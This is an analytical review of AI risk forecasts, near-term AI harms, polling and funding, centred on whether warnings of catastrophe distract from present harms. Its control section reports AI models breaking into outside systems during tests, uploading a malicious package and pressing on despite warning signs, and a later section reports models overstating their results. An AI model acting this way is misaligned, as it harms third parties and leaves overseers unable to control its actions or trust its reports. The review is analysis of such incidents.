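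The groups disagreed less about AI's eventual power than about how soon it would come. Both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included disasters such as the loss of half the population, the sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These sceptics were therefore much less comfortable about AI than the 2009 panel's outreach plan would suggest.

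The organisers also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to that would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of what a good question does for a sceptic who starts at 1 percent:

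- The sceptic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer will be yes.
- If it is yes, the sceptic's estimate of the risk rises to 3.37 percent.
- If it is no, the estimate falls to 0.41 percent.

The two results, weighted by their probabilities, average 1 percent again, as they must for someone whose beliefs are consistent. So a sceptic could react reasonably to alarming news and still be far below 20 percent.

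A tournament that the same institute ran in 2022 now offers some evidence on which kind of forecaster to trust. It gathered 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This counts against the sceptics' long timescales more than against their doubts about extinction, since they could be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that killing everyone is very hard.

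### The shorter-term list

The panel's warnings about crime have come true. In a 2014 memo, Horvitz imagined malware that would follow people from one device to another, run experiments to improve its skills, and then steal in secret. In 2025 AAAI's second panel listed real cases. Romance scammers were using AI to change their faces during live video calls, and a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. The panel had pictured a patient, specialised virus, whereas criminals and governments have mostly used general-purpose models. But the panel was right to call for defences before there was any evidence of such crimes.

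Waltz's subgroup asked what would follow when machines appeared to care about people, which must have seemed a minor topic beside weapons and medicine. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 percent had used AI as a companion (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although lonely people may be more likely to want such a friend. The 2025 panel also cites a lawsuit in which a mother said that a chatbot had led her son to kill himself. The 2009 panel deserves credit for raising the question when no product came close to causing the problem on this scale.

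The panel's technical requests have been only partly met. It wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and how unsure they were. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 70 percent of those who answered the questions on trustworthiness still rated work on models that describe their own reasoning as important or very important. About 60 percent disagreed that the problem of false statements or that of trustworthiness would be solved soon. On weapons, the second panel wrote that autonomous systems "have arrived in force".

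The panel judged near-term harms better than the pace of AI, because its members could work out what a criminal or a lonely teenager would do with abilities that researchers were already developing. To judge the long-term risks, they had to guess which abilities would exist.

### Control

In 2026 several companies lost control of AI models on a small scale. Anthropic examined four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, Claude models broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks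 recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to conceal what they did in these four cases. The four do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

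People made the first mistake in Anthropic's cases, and the models were roughly following their instructions, so the incidents are poor evidence that machines want power. But the models carried on despite signs of a problem, which makes the incidents much better evidence for Norbert Wiener's older worry that a machine will keep pursuing the purpose people gave it after circumstances have made that purpose wrong.

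*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In August it had already announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

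These pauses show that some experts feel the urgency too, so the contrast that Horvitz and Selman drew with the biologists of 1975 no longer holds. Seventeen years after the panel met, a leading laboratory halted its own experiments because they might be dangerous, and then relied on containment, as the biologists had. The parallel is imperfect, since the biologists' moratorium covered a whole field and OpenAI's September pause covered one company for eleven days.

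The panel's main judgement about control still stands, but only because nothing has tested it. The panel doubted that people would lose control on a large scale, and in these cases people regained it. Some sceptics in the forecasting study would want to see a model copy itself and avoid shutdown before worrying much more. Breaking into other people's computers is a step towards that, but a model that does so to finish an assigned test hasn't shown that it would resist a shutdown. However, a halt order only helps if somebody notices the problem in time and the model is still running where the order can reach it.

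### AI that improves AI

In 2009 the panellists doubted an intelligence explosion because no project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. That reason no longer holds, since researchers now measure how well AI does AI research, and their results differ widely.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model ten months earlier would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

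In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set a harder task, asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so reading such reports may be an unreliable way to judge automated research.

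The two results are compatible, because choosing the next experiment efficiently is different from having an idea that makes a new line of experiments worthwhile. A laboratory needs both, so AI can speed up much of the work while people still supply the important ideas. Whether that leads to an explosion depends on how much each round of AI-driven research improves the systems compared with the round before, which neither test measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, the gains shrink, and all the rounds together never add more than five times as much as the first. If *r* is 1.2, the tenth round adds about five times as much as the first, and the total grows without limit.

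The three-month doubling in *TasteVal* can't be used to infer *r*, because human researchers and larger computers produced much of that improvement. The trend also covers less than a year. So the panel's conclusion about an intelligence explosion, like its conclusion about control, remains untested, even though the state of the field no longer supports it.

### How a reasonable judgement can fail

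Progress in 2009 was slow. The panellists knew the methods of the time as well as anyone, and those methods would probably not have led to today's systems. But they were wrong to judge future methods by what they knew of existing ones. Similarly, an engineer in 1935 could have correctly shown that propeller aircraft would never fly faster than sound, without ruling out supersonic flight by other kinds of aircraft.

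A forecast can also be sound even if the unlikely outcome happens. A doctor who tells each of ten patients that they have a 10 percent chance of complications should expect one of them to have complications, and that patient has no reason to call the doctor incompetent. If the panel had given a 10 percent chance to AI like today's by 2026, its judgement might look good now. Because it gave no number, its defenders and critics can disagree about whether it allowed for this outcome. McAllester did give numbers for the singularity, and readers can check the first of them in 2034.

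The panellists' earliest estimate for human-level AI falls in 2029, the same year as Kurzweil's. So at least one member considered his timetable possible, but the chairs' public summary mentioned only that the group was comfortable overall.

The panel could have protected itself by naming the developments that would change its members' minds, as the forecasters did in 2023. Working machine perception would have been an obvious candidate, since Selman later said its arrival was the main reason opinion had changed. By then the panel had left its reassurance unrevised for about five years.

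## Whether warnings of catastrophe lower public concern about near-term harms

Critics who call warnings of AI catastrophe a distraction expect the warnings to make people worry less about problems such as bias, fraud and lost jobs. The most direct test found no consistent drop in concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people alarming headlines about AI and then asked them to rate its more immediate dangers. Most ratings stayed level or rose slightly, but one fell. Participants read the headlines only once, so the study doesn't test the effect of years of warnings, which is what worries the critics.

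### Three experiments in 2024

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

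Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introductory text. Another read five about immediate risks, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

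Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, because a person could give a high rating to a problem that seemed either probable or serious. Study 2 therefore asked about each separately, and Study 3 asked all three questions.

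Reading headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, so the headlines may have made people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

Immediate harms remained the greater worry. In Study 3, participants thought them more likely than existential harms and thought AI more capable of causing them, even after reading about existential risk. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, although extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. Participants may have given the highest rating to anything that sounded bad. If so, the impact question is a poor way to compare very different harms.

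### The drop in Study 2

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously if its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no effect, about one test in twenty will still pass that threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, so even if all of them were false, three or four would probably have passed. The adjustment raises each p-value to allow for the number of tests, so a result has to be much clearer to count.

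The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
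| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 casts some doubt on the claim in the paper's title. Its adjusted p-value narrowly misses the usual threshold, but the difference between 0.051 and 0.049 is unimportant. The drop is also larger than the 0.31-point rise that the headlines produced in the capability rating for existential harm on the ten-point scale. The critics would predict such an effect, because a biased hiring tool may seem trivial to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

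The adjustment also makes it easier to conclude that there was no distraction. It reduces false positives but makes researchers more likely to miss real effects, which is the more serious mistake for a paper whose main finding is that there was no effect.

Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the drop. It had more participants, and their impact rating for immediate harm rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The margin of error implied by the published figures runs from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely under Study 3's conditions.

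However, half the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Each person in Study 2 also rated only one statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. Rating the whole list may have reminded them of harms that the headlines had put out of their minds.

### Why "no consistent effect" is weaker than "no effect"

Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no "consistent evidence" that warnings "systematically distract" people. Their title makes the stronger claim that the warnings don't distract. Study 3 makes a large drop in concern unlikely but can't rule out a small one. If Studies 2 and 3 deserve equal weight, the average effect on the perceived impact of immediate harms is a drop of about 0.15, with a margin of error that includes zero.

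To show that warnings have no meaningful effect, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a drop in concern would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. A drop of 0.15 after reading five headlines might fade by the next day or grow with each new round of warnings.

Hoes described the result accurately in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstated it by reporting that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post also objected that Hoes had announced the paper by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". Her use of that phrase makes it unlikely that she favours the people who warn about extinction.

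### What the experiments could not capture

Both the treatment and control groups had lived through 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news. The experiments therefore compared people who had probably seen many warnings with people who had seen five more. If most of the distraction had already happened, it would have affected both groups equally.

ChatGPT rewrote the headlines in a consistent style, which may have removed some of the originals' drama and made them weaker than real warnings. People who sign up for online studies may also know more about technology than the general public, and so be harder to surprise.

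A more basic problem is that participants rated each harm separately. Someone can give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and deepfakes, but a newspaper editor with room for one story has to choose. The control group read nothing, so reading about extinction did not take the place of reading about bias. To see what happens when one story replaces another, researchers would need to compare the group that read about existential risks with the group that read about immediate risks. The first two studies collected some rankings, but the article tests the distraction hypothesis with the separate ratings.

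The questions also reminded people of the harms by naming them. In everyday life, a person distracted from biased decisions doesn't think about them, but a survey that mentions them brings them to mind. A better test would be to ask an open question, such as "What worries you about AI?", before showing participants any list.

Longer exposure has a stronger effect on fear of extinction, at least for some people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026, and perceived risk rose among those new to the subject. But the audience had chosen to come, and because the survey was about existential risk, it can't show whether their concern about other harms changed.

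### What people choose when they have to choose

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times. Because people had to choose between messages, they could not give them all a high score.

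Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can distort the result, as when a message about a therapy chatbot that made its user doubt reality lowered the score of the mental-health theme. The test also measured what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, which is different from what they fear most.

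Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for advocacy groups, want the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risk. To get those rules, they recommend campaigning on jobs and children. They therefore expect concern about near-term harms to help reduce catastrophic risk, whereas the critics expect worry about catastrophe to hurt work on those harms.

The polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 Americans between 31 March and 2 April and found a similar order when they rated each danger separately.

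| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Fewer people were very concerned about bias, a central topic in AI ethics, than about any of the other fourteen dangers in YouGov's main list. YouGov asked about the end of the human race in a separate question. Even if warnings of extinction have displaced discussion of bias, they haven't made extinction the public's main fear. People may worry most about harms they expect to encounter, and far more of them have seen a deepfake than have learned that an algorithm treated them unfairly.

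A decline in human oversight ranked second on YouGov's list, but it could describe either a benefits office that relies too much on software or the beginning of a loss of control. Travis M. compared 16 concerns in *What's scaring people about AI?* and found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control well ahead of the rest. Authoritarian control is also hard to classify because it worries both the AI ethics and the AI safety communities.

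Other polls found more fear of AI itself. GZERO Media (2026) described a June 2026 survey of several countries in which loss of human control, job losses and misuse were among the most common concerns. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

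Poll results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When respondents had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. So many people who worry that AI could threaten human survival still consider human misuse the bigger problem. But that choice doesn't separate near-term harms from catastrophes, because human misuse could include a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic.

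People also rank AI low among the issues that concern them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which about 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. For most voters, inflation or health care therefore probably competes with AI bias for attention far more than extinction does.

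### Whether the worries rise together

In most polls, fear of extinction from AI and concern about its other harms have both risen. If the fear crowded out other concerns, one might expect them to fall as it rose. YouGov (2025) found that between March and June 2025 the share of Americans who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 37 to 43 percent, while the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. Both changes are close to the polls' margins of error. In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reported that the share who believed AI posed a risk of extinction within twenty years had risen from 20 percent in 2023 to 25 percent. Over the same period, the share who thought AI creates more problems than it solves rose by 8 points to 65 percent.

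Concern about jobs has grown as well. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that worry has also risen among young adults.

In one YouGov series, though, concern about a near-term harm fell. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry dropped from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, while fear of extinction had been rising that spring. But the share was back up to 41 percent by April 2026, when fear of extinction was slightly higher still, so the two don't seem closely connected.

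These trends are evidence against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of concern among dangers. They don't show that warnings of catastrophe are harmless, because AI also became more capable and more widely used over the same years, which could have increased every kind of worry. Concern about deepfakes might have risen by 10 points instead of 5 if people had heard less about extinction. Settling that would require a comparison with people who heard fewer warnings.

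The warnings may never have held much of the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Reports of harm to identifiable children apparently led more people to look up regulation than warnings of human extinction had.

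### A harder test

A better experiment would last six months. Researchers could recruit a random sample of 6,000 people and send each of them a weekly news digest. Each week, one group would get a real, unedited warning about AI catastrophe, another would get a report on a near-term harm, a third would get a story unrelated to AI, and a fourth would get both the warning and the report. The digests would otherwise be identical. Comparing the groups would show whether warnings lower concern about near-term harms even when people also read about those harms, or only when the warnings replace other stories.

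Each month, participants would first say in their own words what worried them about AI. They would then divide $100 among charities working on AI catastrophe, near-term AI harms and problems unrelated to AI. The researchers would pay out some of these donations so that the choices had real consequences. The charities unrelated to AI are essential because, with only two options, every extra dollar for preventing catastrophe would have to come from near-term work. This would look like distraction even if participants were no less concerned about near-term harms.

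Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read no AI stories give $20 to near-term AI work, $10 to preventing catastrophe and $70 to everything else. Those who read the warnings might respond in either of these ways:

- They give $16 to near-term work, $18 to preventing catastrophe and $66 to the rest. The warnings have taken money from near-term work, as the critics fear.
- They give $22, $16 and $62. The warnings have made people more willing to spend on AI problems of both kinds.

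The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say $2 of the $100. If people's gifts to near-term work typically differ from the average by about $20 (the standard deviation), groups of 1,500 would give a margin of error of about $1.40, small enough to rule out a $2 loss if the true effect were close to zero. A final round three months after the last digest would show whether any effect lasted.

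Existing polls could provide a cheaper, rougher test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who worry about this rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If fear of extinction makes people worry less about other harms, liberals' concern about deepfakes, privacy and jobs should have grown more slowly than conservatives' over those years. Politics would complicate the comparison, since liberals may have come to distrust technology companies for other reasons.

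Either test would measure only how the public responds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that Hoes and Gilardi's result also leaves open how warnings affect agenda-setting, funding and regulation. A few hundred editors, grant-makers and legislators could shift their attention even if the public's concerns stayed the same.

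## Whether warnings of catastrophe divert money, research and lawmaking

Funding to prevent an AI catastrophe has grown much faster than funding to deal with near-term harms, but nobody has shown that one grew at the other's expense. Journalists still write mostly about near-term harms, and legislators pass laws against them. When the European Union postponed its main rules on AI in hiring, lending and policing in 2026, the pressure came largely from businesses that found the rules costly and unclear, not from people who feared extinction.

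The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but foundations have limited money and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. If warnings of catastrophe do displace work on near-term harms, the effect is more likely to appear in budgets and hearing schedules than in opinion polls.

### The argument in two premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally in order to test it. Their version runs roughly as follows:

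1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

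Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of catastrophe, since it both attracted investors and alarmed people. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives had the same influence while playing risks down, so it probably comes from money and power. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation can draw attention away from current harms, but they attribute this to ordinary commercial motives.

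On the third effect, they observe that companies often have to discuss present failures because such failures damage their brands. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, the chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. On the fourth, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

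They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can bring attention to others. But they acknowledge some real trade-offs. A person worried about current harms might ask developers to remove biased and toxic text from a model's training data, but a person worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. Overall, they judge the claims of distraction "largely unsupported".

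One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers have reason to check the argument themselves. The reconstruction also sets too high a bar for the critics by requiring all four effects. A critic could give up three of them and still be right if executives alone crowded other people out of the debate. The evidence on the fourth effect comes mostly from one governor in one year, and California enacted a law on catastrophic risk the year after.

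### An early test in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an analysis by Grunewald, who looked in late 2023 for signs that that year's warnings of catastrophe had hurt work on current harms. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about catastrophe, but also reported some evidence for the other side.

The main policy of that year, President Biden's October executive order on AI, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Ethics organisations also kept their funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, not long after the extinction statement, it gave another $1.1 million over two years.

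Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in searches for existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most other effects were too small to tell apart from zero. Grunewald assumed that general interest in AI was the only common cause of these searches, and admitted that this was unrealistic.

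This evidence looks different three years later. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending both its measures on bias and its reporting duties for powerful models. Federal protection against near-term harms therefore shrank without fear of superintelligence causing it. Since Grunewald wrote, ethics organisations have attracted larger pledges, but funding for work on catastrophe has grown by much more.

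The copyright result also shows how hard such figures are to interpret. Grunewald's model implied that interest in existential risk reduced searches for copyright, yet those searches were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the warnings than before. Both can be true if the searches would have risen further without that interest.

### Share, amount and the missing comparison

People on both sides often confuse a falling share with a falling amount. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI's dangers in one year and 200 the next, and the proportion about catastrophe rather than near-term harms rises from 10 to 40 percent. The share about near-term harms then falls from 90 to 60 percent, but the number of stories about them rises from 90 to 120.

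The larger number doesn't show whether the warnings diverted anything either, because that depends on what would have happened without them. The last two rows of this table give two possibilities.

| | All stories | About catastrophe | About near-term harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Second year, with warnings | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Second year without warnings, if coverage had doubled anyway | 200 | 20 | 180 |
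| Second year without warnings, if coverage had barely grown | 110 | 11 | 99 |

If new products would have doubled coverage anyway, the warnings reduced the number of stories about near-term harms by 60, but if the warnings caused most of the growth, they increased it by 21. The first two rows, the only ones anyone can observe, are the same in both cases. Nearly all the available data on money, research and law are like the data in those two rows.

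### Money

The largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reported that the funder's commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field had doubled in 2025 and would roughly triple in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders in this area. The totals below are the sums of its figures. They are estimates and count some money twice.

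On the other side, ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its five priorities as democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* describes an earlier ethics initiative run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard.

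| Source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Thirteen funders listed by Manifund, including Coefficient | AI safety | About $570 million in 2025, about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
| Humanity AI | AI in the public interest | $500 million over five years |
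| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | University research on AI ethics | $26 million from 2017 to 2022 |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. The gap is wider for individual organisations. Nine groups, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, each received $500,000 in Humanity AI's first round, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026). Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation, for alignment research.

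The two columns of spending don't match the two camps exactly. Humanity AI's money will also support artists and schools, and the foundations will spend part of it through programmes they already run, so not all of it is new. On the other side, Manifund's count includes the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend part of its AI money on a near-term harm, the technology's effect on young people.

Even so, the share of philanthropy going to near-term harms has almost certainly fallen while the amount has risen. Whether anyone diverted money depends on where it would have gone otherwise. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their other main causes are global health and farm animals, and Coefficient says it is greatly increasing its grants for those as well. Its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, according to its *2025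 Letter from the CEO*. So Coefficient did not cut its other programmes to expand its AI programme, and if Moskovitz and Tuna had never worried about AI, their money would more likely have bought malaria nets than audits of hiring software. To keep its policy work independent of AI and biosecurity companies, Coefficient by default passes its stakes in them to the Against Malaria Foundation.

AlgorithmWatch thinks warnings of catastrophe are already visibly diverting money, and cites the grants OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman systems. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI probably wouldn't have given that money to its critics in AI ethics otherwise. It would be much stronger evidence if the Ford or MacArthur foundation had cut its spending on near-term work to move into catastrophic risk, but both have increased that spending.

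Public money is harder to sort between catastrophic risks and near-term harms. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the national research agency put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a university programme on trustworthy AI. The taskforce's allocation was about three times the programme's, but both figures leave out many smaller research grants. The institute now also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A treasury chooses between programmes in a way that separate philanthropists don't, so government spending is a better place to look for diversion than foundation spending.

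### Research

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities are about the same size, at least at the main conferences. *Mind the Gap!* searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 about safety alone, 2,959 about ethics alone and 609 that mixed the two. But totals for the whole period can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster after 2023 without competition from safety.

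Together, these papers made up only about 6 percent of the total. The other 94 percent were mostly about making AI more capable or applying it, so either field can draw many more recruits from that work than from the other field. A student who turns to safety after reading a warning is therefore more likely to have given up work on better image recognition than work on biased sentencing. Some students must have chosen between safety and work on biased sentencing, but nobody has counted them.

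Research on AI safety and AI ethics also overlaps more than the common picture of two opposed camps suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 percent had a record that mixed the two subjects, more than kept to either one. Most collaborations still stayed within one group.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers treat each other's work. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and used a language model to score how much each engaged with the other field's ideas. By their measure, 95.4 percent did not engage substantially. The public quarrel between the fields rarely appeared in the research. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and ethics researchers wrote most of those.

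The scores are rough, since the researchers' ratings and the model's at first matched only moderately well. But if safety's questions were taking over ethics research, ethics researchers would probably discuss them more, and three-quarters of the ethics papers never mention safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields need some of the same work. Researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions, audit the model, prevent its misuse and make it forget private data. Money for these projects can help a rejected loan applicant as well as a laboratory that fears losing control of its model. Other safety work is less likely to benefit both fields. About a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field dealt with making models robust against attack, but none of the 59 papers that combined the two fields' problems did.

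### The press

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI in 16,312 articles and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks made up 50.6 percent of these effects. Existential risks made up 7.24 percent and ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental damage.

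The period includes the spring of 2023, when the warnings were loudest, so they probably did not dominate the news for long. They could still have displaced other stories for a few weeks, because an average over nearly three years would hide such a brief change. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent some influential newspapers.

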